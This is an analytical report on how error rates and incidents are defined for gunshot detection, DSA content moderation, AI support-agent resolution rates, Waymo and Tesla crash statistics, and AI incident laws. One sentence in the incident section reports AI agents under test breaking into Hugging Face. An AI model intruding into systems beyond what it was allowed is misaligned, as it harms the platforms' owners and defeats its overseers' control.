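In *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024), the New York City Comptroller's auditors compared 7,262 alerts with police records for eight months of 2022 and 2023. Depending on the month, 80% to 92% of alerts did not lead to a confirmed shooting. The police count a shooting as confirmed if they find evidence such as casings, video, a victim or a witness, or if someone reports it to 911.

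#### Whether an unconfirmed alert is a false one

SoundThinking replies in *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* that an unconfirmed alert may still have been set off by gunfire, because people who fire guns leave the scene and often pick up the casings. The police made a similar point and added that later investigation may confirm a shooting, although they don't track these later confirmations.

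The company is right about this, and then-Comptroller Brad Lander overstated his own auditors' findings when he said that "false positives" sent officers out nearly 87% of the time. But SoundThinking's accuracy rate depends on the opposite assumption, that an alert is right unless a customer shows otherwise. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, the police confirmed 122 as shootings, could not confirm 771, and classed 47 as unfounded, for example because of firecrackers. If those classifications are right, between 5% and 87% of the alerts were false. Even 5% is about 14 times the rate Edgeworth calculated, though it comes from a single month in one city.

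To narrow the range, one would need to know how often the police find evidence when someone really has fired a gun. Dividing the 122 confirmed shootings by that share gives an estimate of the real ones:

| Share of real shootings that police can confirm | Real shootings among the 940 alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 813 | 14% |
| 30% | 407 | 57% |
| 60% | 203 | 78% |

The police could estimate this share by checking how often officers find casings or witnesses at places where a camera has recorded gunfire. They could also search thoroughly after a random sample of alerts and record any later confirmations. Staged tests with live rounds and fireworks would measure how well the system distinguishes gunfire from fireworks, but not how often each occurs in a real neighbourhood.

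Similar data were also missing in Fayetteville, North Carolina. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, independent evaluators had no record of whether officers had verified the reported gunshots, so they couldn't say whether ShotSpotter was more accurate than 911 calls.

A system with many false alerts can still be useful. In New York, nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 shootings confirmed in June 2023. But officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm. A city needs both figures to weigh the system's benefits against the officers' time, and the Comptroller recommended that the police publish them. The police neither agreed nor disagreed, but warned that people unfamiliar with the data "could misinterpret the information".

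In February 2025, Lander refused to register a renewal of the contract. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he refused for procedural reasons, including an extra one-year extension that city rules did not allow, and not because of the audit. Lander again criticized the lack of any penalty for false alerts. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) had called the general claim that the company has no contractual liability for false alerts "absolutely false", but the New York performance formula has no term for them.

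### Automated moderation under the Digital Services Act

Article 15(1)(e) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. Under Article 42(2)(c), platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. The Act does not define accuracy, and several platforms used their records of appeals to measure it.

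In its *DSA Transparency report September 2023* (2023), TikTok chose to measure error as the proportion of videos and ads it reinstated after an appeal. This gave an error rate of about 6% and an accuracy rate of about 94%. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 6% is a share of all removals or only of appealed removals. If users appealed one removal in ten, 6% of appealed removals would be 0.6% of all removals.

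#### How often users complain

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) has enough detail to show how much the error rate depends on users complaining. The table below covers posts that software or human reviewers removed from Facebook in the EU from January to June 2025. The percentages are approximate because some of the complaints concern earlier removals.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints as a share of removals | Share of complaints that succeeded | Posts restored as a share of removals |
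|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 13.7% | 55.1% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23.0% | 17.3% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21.4% | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27.2% | 1.0% |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 34.9% | 3.3% |

Facebook looks four times as accurate on spam as on bullying in the last column because users rarely complained about spam removals. When they did complain, they won more often than they did over bullying removals. If they had complained about spam as often as about bullying, and still won the same share of complaints, the figure for spam would have been 6.3%.

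Meta's official indicator was the "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically removed content that it later restored. PPC Land's *1,000 Meta staff process 61.4m content actions under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, down from 7.47% in an earlier period. For posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the 4.1% must also include other things, most likely closed accounts. Facebook's software closed about 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months, and less than 1% of closed accounts were restored after a complaint.

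Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". The overturn rate also leaves out harmful posts that the software failed to remove. In the same period, Facebook left up about 190,000 posts that users had reported, and removed them only after those users appealed.

#### Reversed appeals as a minimum

Complaint records can still be used to estimate a minimum error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) gives the example of a platform that promises to make mistakes in no more than 3% of removals. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, and the platform has broken its promise, regardless of how many users didn't appeal. This conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. If only 10,000 users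 had won their appeals, the records would not show whether the platform had kept its promise.

The three Meta researchers point out that this check requires the platform to set a target in advance, which the DSA does not require. The check is also useless if the platform defines accuracy as the share of decisions it did not overturn, because the two numbers then come from the same records.

The platform also judges the appeals itself. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the law's first two years. Users who lose can go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues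 cite. There were few cases, and users chose which ones to pursue, so the 52% would not apply to all rejected appeals. But the figure is good evidence that a rejected appeal does not prove the removal was right.

#### What the first standard reports show

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the vague term "accuracy" would allow poor reporting. Taken literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. If 1% of posts break the rules, software that never removes anything is 99% accurate. They argued that platforms should report precision and recall instead.

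The Commission's standard templates now require accuracy, precision and recall, along with a description of how the platform calculated them. For the largest platforms, the first reports on these templates cover July to December 2025 and were due in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results:

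| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The templates have shown that software can miss many violations and still have a high accuracy rate. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, yet its software caught only about half of the violations. This is possible because most posts are harmless, and leaving them up counts as a correct decision. YouTube's accuracy is almost 99%, despite a recall so low that it may reflect an unusual method of calculation rather than the software's performance.

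The platforms also seem to calculate accuracy from different totals. TikTok's accuracy is lower than both its precision and its recall, which can happen only if its total includes relatively few harmless posts that the software correctly left up. Facebook's total must include many such posts. The two accuracy rates are therefore not comparable, and TikTok's lower rate doesn't mean that its software is worse.

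Snapchat reported 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy, but these figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. At that recall and precision, its software would catch 950 of 1,000 violations and also remove about 61 harmless posts. Its accuracy on those 1,061 posts would be 950 / 1,061, or about 90%, and including the harmless posts it correctly left up would only raise that figure.

Recall is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires an estimate of the violations that nobody found. TikTok's recall figure is 93.8%. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives the same percentage for the share of violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without prior human review. If the two are the same statistic, TikTok's "recall" leaves out violations that nobody found, as Meta's proactive rate does.

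Changes in method also make it hard to compare one platform's figures over time. TikTok reported accuracy of about 94% in September 2023, 99.2% in the first half of 2025 and 91.8% in the second half. Over that period, the company began counting more kinds of automated actions, adopted the new templates, and included comments in its removals for the first time. The drop of more than seven points in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that its moderation got worse.

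#### Which decisions count as automated

An error rate for automated tools also depends on which decisions the platform classes as automated. Under the DSA, platforms must give users a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content, and send a copy to a public database. Each statement records whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated.

Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million of these statements with the platforms' own reports for the same six months. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but classed none of their statements as fully automated, so the database would give a denominator of zero for an error rate on their fully automated decisions. X marked almost all of its statements as not automated. The researchers considered this implausible because X had made nearly all of the decisions on the day the content appeared.

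The number of decisions often differed too. For content that platforms restricted on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, YouTube reported 30 million actions, excluding ads, but the database held only 170,000 statements. X reported 21 million actions but had submitted no statements. Facebook's two totals, 172 million and 184 million, were much closer.

Such gaps prevent outsiders from using the database to check the error rates, though they don't prove that the rates are wrong. Only four of the eight platforms provided a breakdown by language, and X covered just seven of the EU's 24 official languages. Three others reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content.

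### Customers who leave without complaining

Companies that sell AI customer-service agents often advertise a resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the agent solved the customer's problem. Intercom's agent, Fin, has an average rate of 51% before customization, according to Anthropic's undated case study *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*.

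Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* criticizes rival measures for treating a customer who gives up as a success, and describes resolution as a problem "genuinely solved". Intercom's billing rule is looser. Replying to bosbeest's forum post *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the company said it bills for a resolution when the user "gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help", which would include a customer who reads a useless answer and closes the window.

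Another vendor, SparrowDesk, counts and bills for both confirmed resolutions, in which the customer writes something like "That helped", and assumed ones, in which the customer leaves and does not reply for 24 hours. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 200 confirm that the agent helped, 350 leave silently and 450 ask for a person. The vendor would report a resolution rate of 55%, but only 20% of customers said their problem was solved. A vendor that charges for each resolution also earns more if it counts silence as a resolution.

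Many silent customers probably did get what they needed, since few people tell a chatbot that it helped. Counting only the confirmed cases would therefore underestimate the agent's success rate, although counting every silent customer as a success overestimates it. Publishing the confirmed and silent cases separately would let buyers see how much of the rate depends on assuming that silent customers were helped.

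Checking whether customers come back would also help. Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if they email or phone instead, according to a user's post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). In May 2026, another user asked Intercom to calculate how often customers make contact again after an assumed resolution, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026). Intercom has since marked the request "Released". A recontact rate would reveal some false resolutions, but not those where the customer gave up or switched to another company.

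## Crash statistics for automated driving

Car crashes are harder to overlook than the errors in complaint records because they damage cars, injure people and lead to police reports, and many cars with automated driving send the manufacturer a record of the impact. But crash rates also depend on definitions, and Waymo and Tesla, the two companies with the best-known figures in the United States, use very different ones. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla also launched a small robotaxi service in June 2025.

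Suppose FSD drifts towards oncoming traffic. The driver grabs the wheel, which switches FSD off, but loses control and hits another car eight seconds later. Both cars' airbags inflate. Tesla would not count this as an FSD crash, because it counts only crashes where FSD was on within the five seconds before impact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, would still require Tesla to report it, because its limit is 30 seconds. If no airbag had inflated and nobody had gone to hospital, the crash would appear in neither count.

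| Choice | Tesla's FSD figures | Waymo's figures | NHTSA's reporting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which collisions count | "Major" ones, in which an airbag or similar restraint fires; "minor" ones separately | Any injury, airbag deployment, or serious injury | Depends on the type of system and the damage |
| When the system must have been on | Within 5 seconds of the crash | Cars have no human driver | Within 30 seconds of the crash |
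| Effect of a human takeover | Removes the crash after 5 seconds | Does not arise | Removes the crash after 30 seconds |
| Roads | All, with highways also shown separately | City streets, without freeways | All public roads |
| Compared with | US average and manually driven Teslas | Human drivers in the same areas | Nothing |

Whoever compiles crash statistics must also decide whether to exclude crashes the automated vehicle didn't cause. Waymo and NHTSA both count crashes regardless of who caused them, which avoids arguments about blame but includes cases where another driver ran into a stationary car.

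### NHTSA's reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has imposed its own definition of a crash through a Standing General Order, which now applies to about 106 companies. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking allegedly made two other cars collide. Companies that fail to report face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

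Not every crash has to be reported. The thresholds are stricter for automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, than for driver-assistance systems such as FSD.

| Outcome | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
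| Damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The $1,000 rule came in with the amendment that took effect in June 2025. The amendment also dropped driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle, and it stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out minor cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, because they rarely helped its investigations. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but report counts from before and after the change can't be compared without restating them. Consumer Reports complained that the amendment did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

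The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates per mile. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add requirements for mileage, near misses or independent verification of the reports. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a scorecard for comparing technologies. The agency can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

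Companies also report only the crashes they know about. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call.

### Waymo's crashes at four thresholds

Waymo uses its reports under the federal order to compare its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows how many of the crashes during those miles met each of four thresholds. The counts are approximate because they come from Waymo's rounded figures.

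| What counts as a failure | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag inflates in the Waymo car | 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's crash rate is about 60 times higher in the first row than in the last, although both rows cover the same cars and miles. The comparison with human drivers changes much less, because each threshold applies to both Waymo and the human drivers. This comparison is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver in these areas. The last row is informative even with only three crashes, because human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

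The two airbag rows differ in whose airbag counts. In roughly five out of six of Waymo's airbag crashes, only someone else's airbag inflated, compared with about one in three for human drivers. Waymo's advantage is also relatively small in rear-end crashes. It had 34 with an airbag deployment, compared with 57 expected from human drivers. If Waymo published only the third row, readers would miss most of these crashes.

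Counting every contact as a collision would make the comparison with human drivers unreliable. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such bumps. Waymo (2023) suggested counting only collisions that people would normally report, such as the two police-reportable ones in its first million driverless miles.

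#### The human benchmark

NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about

3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles

and Waymo's advantage would drop from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbags or serious injuries, where it has an advantage of at least 82% anyway.

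Location has a larger effect. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% lower than the human rate there but only 66% lower than the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo compares its cars with drivers in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't fully adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

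Waymo also excludes some events that companies may have to report under the federal order, such as crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked. It excludes them because police data do not count such vehicles either. Its serious-injury count relies on police reports, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get one, so that count could be slightly low.

The injury count may also have a small gap. Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. Under the text of the 2025 order, though, a robotaxi operator would not have to report a crash in which another car hit the robotaxi, damage was below $1,000, no airbag inflated, and someone had a sore neck but did not go to hospital. Few crashes are likely to meet all these conditions, and Waymo may report them anyway.

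#### The RAVE checklist and Waymo's critics

Waymo says its research follows the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which Scanlon and colleagues published in 2024 for comparing automated and human crash rates. It recommends matching the human and automated data as closely as possible and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system raises the distance between crashes from 750,000 miles to a million, and another raises it from 250,000 to 500,000. Both add 250,000 miles, but the first prevents 25% of crashes and the second prevents 50%.

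The human and automated rates must also use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the crashed-vehicle figure. Using the crash figure would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

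Waymo calls the checklist a consensus of best practices and says it is becoming an international standard. Scanlon also led the study behind Waymo's human benchmark, so the checklist is not fully independent of the company. Readers can still judge the recommendations on their merits, and anyone can check Waymo's calculations because the company publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes in each category.

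David Zipper, a transport researcher at MIT, argues in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026) that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. An equivalent trip might have a sober professional driver in a new car, while Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo agrees that a comparison with taxi drivers would be useful but says there are no public data for one. It also cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. This suggests that newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage, though it does not address drunk driving.

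The results have also been stable. In a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists. The reductions are now 93% and 86% over nearly five times that distance.

### Tesla's FSD figures

Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for miles between crashes in 2018. They covered Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system used mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Comparing Autopilot with the average for all roads therefore made it look safer than it was. In November 2025, Tesla published a new report specifically on FSD, with separate figures for highways and other roads. According to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, the company also defined "major collision" for the first time, as one that sets off airbags or other single-use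 restraints.

The new report put FSD at about 5.1 million miles per major collision and the average US driver at 699,000, according to *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, a copy of an article from The Verge. Tesla advertised this as seven times fewer major collisions. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that in February 2026 the company gave a figure of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. By November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a pseudonymous critic of the company.

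#### Airbags compared with tow trucks

The main problem is that Tesla uses different definitions for its own cars and for the US average. For its own cars, it counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys. For the US average, Tesla says it counts all vehicles involved in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag.

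Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized this mismatch in a letter to NHTSA, which Markey's office (2026) published in June. They noted that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes instead. Their letter draws on a Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla's figures exaggerated FSD's safety about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. If that correction applies to the original claim, "seven times fewer" becomes about 2.4 times fewer.

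Tesla's US average for "major" crashes seems much too high in a rough comparison with Waymo's benchmark. By that benchmark, human drivers' own airbags inflate in an estimated 1.06 crashes per million miles on city streets. Tesla's average is equivalent to 1.43 "major" crashes per million miles on all roads. A true airbag rate for all roads would probably be below 1.06, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

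The same mismatch affects the figures for minor collisions. Tesla has no direct national count of these, so it multiplies its estimate for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. If the estimate for major collisions is three times too high, so is the one for minor collisions. Tesla also uses its own fleet to split the US average between highways and other roads. Neither the minor-collision figures nor the breakdown by road type therefore independently confirms the figures for major collisions.

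Tesla replies that the tow-away data are the closest federal match for its major collisions, because most crashes in the broader police database involve only property damage. It acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower the calculated US average, and says the comparison with manually driven Teslas is the most direct.

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features is better, because the cars are similar and Tesla measures both groups in the same way. It also shows a smaller advantage. In Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its requests for exemptions from European rules, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than those cars, depending on the type of road. That is 1.7 to 3.2 times fewer, instead of seven or nine. The result still favours FSD, but drivers choose when to switch it on, and they may avoid using it in difficult conditions.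 The figures also cover the software and a supervising human together, so they don't show how safe the software would be alone.

Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's report supports no useful conclusion. That is fair for the comparison with the US average, but too harsh for the comparison within Tesla's fleet, which still provides weak evidence.

#### Takeovers and missing data

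The senators also object to Tesla's five-second window, because a driver may take over from FSD in a dangerous situation and crash more than five seconds later. NHTSA says its own 30-second window allows for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. At 65 mph, a car covers about 160 yards in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30. The longer window will include some crashes unrelated to FSD, and the shorter one will miss some that FSD caused. Tesla could publish crash counts for both windows.

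Tesla's figures also depend on cars sending data after a crash. The company acknowledges that poor reception or damage to a car's communication system can prevent this. The worst crashes are the most likely to destroy the equipment, so the omissions could be concentrated among deaths and serious injuries.

A shift in where people drive can also change the crash rate. Motorhead reports that city and other non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 report. City driving is harder, so miles per collision could fall even if the software stayed the same. In the federal data, airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose 186% on non-highway roads and 160% on highways between the first nine months of 2025 and the same period of 2026. Mileage also grew quickly, so these increases alone don't show that the crash rate rose.

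#### What Tesla withholds from the federal data

Outsiders would find it hard to check Tesla's figures against its federal reports because companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the system version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports and withholds the written account in 99.9% of them, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

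Without the version or the written account, readers usually can't tell whether a crash involved FSD or Autopilot. They can't work out an FSD crash rate either, because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order. NHTSA says the law prevents it from releasing properly claimed business secrets, although its chief counsel can reject a claim. The senators asked why NHTSA allows Tesla to withhold so much.

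Lambert has tried to fill the gap by matching the remaining fields, such as the city, vehicle and time, with local news reports of fatal crashes. In *Tesla's record month* (2026), he counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, and found that the public had never connected those four with Autopilot or FSD. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026), Hill and Parkinson reported further cases in November. These reports show that a system was on shortly before impact, but not that it caused the crash. As Lambert acknowledges, Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than any other company's customers do.

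### Tesla's robotaxis in the federal reports

Tesla's robotaxis count as automated driving, so the stricter thresholds apply to them. By February 2026 they had been in 14 reported crashes in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that they had driven about 800,000 miles, or about 57,000 miles per crash. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compared this rate with three human benchmarks. The last row of the table adds a fourth, based on the 2022 police data.

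| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | How many times worse the robotaxis look |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate that includes unreported minor collisions | 200,000 | 3.5 |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4.0 |
| NHTSA figure used by EVXL | 500,000 | 8.8 |
| Police-reported crashed vehicles, 2022 | 304,000 | 5.3 |

The 500,000-mile benchmark seems to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles, the mismatch described earlier, which would explain why it makes the robotaxis look worst. All four comparisons also use federal reports for the robotaxis, which can include very slight contacts, but human figures that leave many of these out. Allowing only for chance, 14 crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 34,000 miles to one in 105,000. The robotaxis may well crash more often than human drivers, but these figures can't show by how much. The early cars also carried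 human safety monitors, who may have prevented other crashes.

Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes until May 2026, when it released 17. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, most of the crashes were not the fault of the automated system. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two that happened while a remote operator was driving. In one of them, in July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. The remote operator took over, sped up and drove it over a curb into a metal fence. Electrek (2026) later reported a third such crash, in Houston, at 2 mph.

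A company that counted only mistakes by its software could leave out crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. A passenger would see them as failures of the robotaxi service, because the remote operator is part of how it works. The federal order avoids this dispute by covering any crash that meets its thresholds if the automated system was on in the 30 seconds before it.

However, its broad definition can include events that some readers would not call crashes. In September 2026, Tesla reported that a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, after which a passenger allegedly sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a crash with a minor injury and hospitalization. Readers can use the written account to decide for themselves whether it was a crash.

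### California's disengagement reports

For years, people compared self-driving companies by their disengagements. A disengagement was a switch to manual driving because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Companies testing automated cars on California roads had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every year.

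The state's definition left each company to decide when safety required a takeover. If a driver took the wheel near a cyclist, one company might report it and another might call it a precaution. Some companies simulated what the car would have done next and left out takeovers that proved unnecessary. That is a sensible way to study the software, but outsiders couldn't check the simulations.

Apple's report for 2018 shows how much this discretion mattered. Until June, Apple counted every disengagement and recorded more than three per mile. From July, it counted only "important" ones, which might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and recorded about one every 2,000 miles. A drop of several thousandfold within months must have come mostly from the new definition, though Apple's cars may also have improved.

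The measure also gave companies an incentive to improve their figures by testing on easy roads or, more dangerously, by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. Because it covered testing, it provided little information about commercial services with no driver on board to take over.

California's newer rules replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the car's ability to drive. They also require data on hard braking and on vehicles that become stuck in the road. Hard braking is a better measure in one respect, because sensors can detect it without anyone judging whether it was necessary. But hard braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. Companies must still judge which events count as system failures, so they keep some of the discretion they had before.

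## What counts as an AI incident in law and in public databases

Many AI failures, unlike a car crash, leave no physical sign, so a law or database that counts AI incidents first has to define them. Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system is linked to harm. Definitions differ on how severe the harm must be, how large a part the system must have played, and whether to include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

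In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the intrusion to European Union regulators, but press accounts agree that California's AI safety law did not require a report.

### Two laws and the OECD definition

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" for statistical and policy purposes but can't compel anyone to report one. The table draws on the comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) and on the text of the California law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

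| | EU: serious incident | California: critical safety incident | OECD: AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Mainly providers of high-risk systems and of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Nobody |
| Kinds of harm | Death, harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Similar to the EU's, plus breaches of labour and intellectual property rights and harm to communities |
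| Severity | "Serious" for most harms; disruption must also be irreversible | Any bodily injury in some cases; in others, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No minimum |
| Causation | Direct or indirect | The event must cause or result in the harm; for catastrophic risks, the model must materially contribute | Direct or indirect |
| Near misses | Excluded | Only deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Excluded |
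| Who decides first | The provider | The developer, though the public can also submit reports | Whoever applies the definition |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise; "without undue delay" for general-purpose models | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |

California's definition covers even a single injury if the developer lost control of the model, but it leaves out many deaths that people might blame on AI. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations. The developer would probably not have to report any of them. The total is above the threshold of 50, but the catastrophic category requires a single incident and one of three kinds of conduct: expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

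This definition was partly a political compromise. In its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm". Another dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Industry groups opposed the bill or asked for amendments, while Anthropic supported it. A legal definition may therefore not be independent of the companies it covers, although legislators debated this one in public and every developer has to use the same text.

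New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The number of jurisdictions with mandatory AI incident reporting is uncertain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists only China and the EU as having such rules for general-purpose AI in July 2025, two months before California enacted SB 53. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) say that only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific reports as of May 2026. China is missing from the second list, so either it dropped its rules in between, the researchers disagree about what counts as an AI-specific reporting duty, or at least one list is incomplete.

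#### When the European deadlines start

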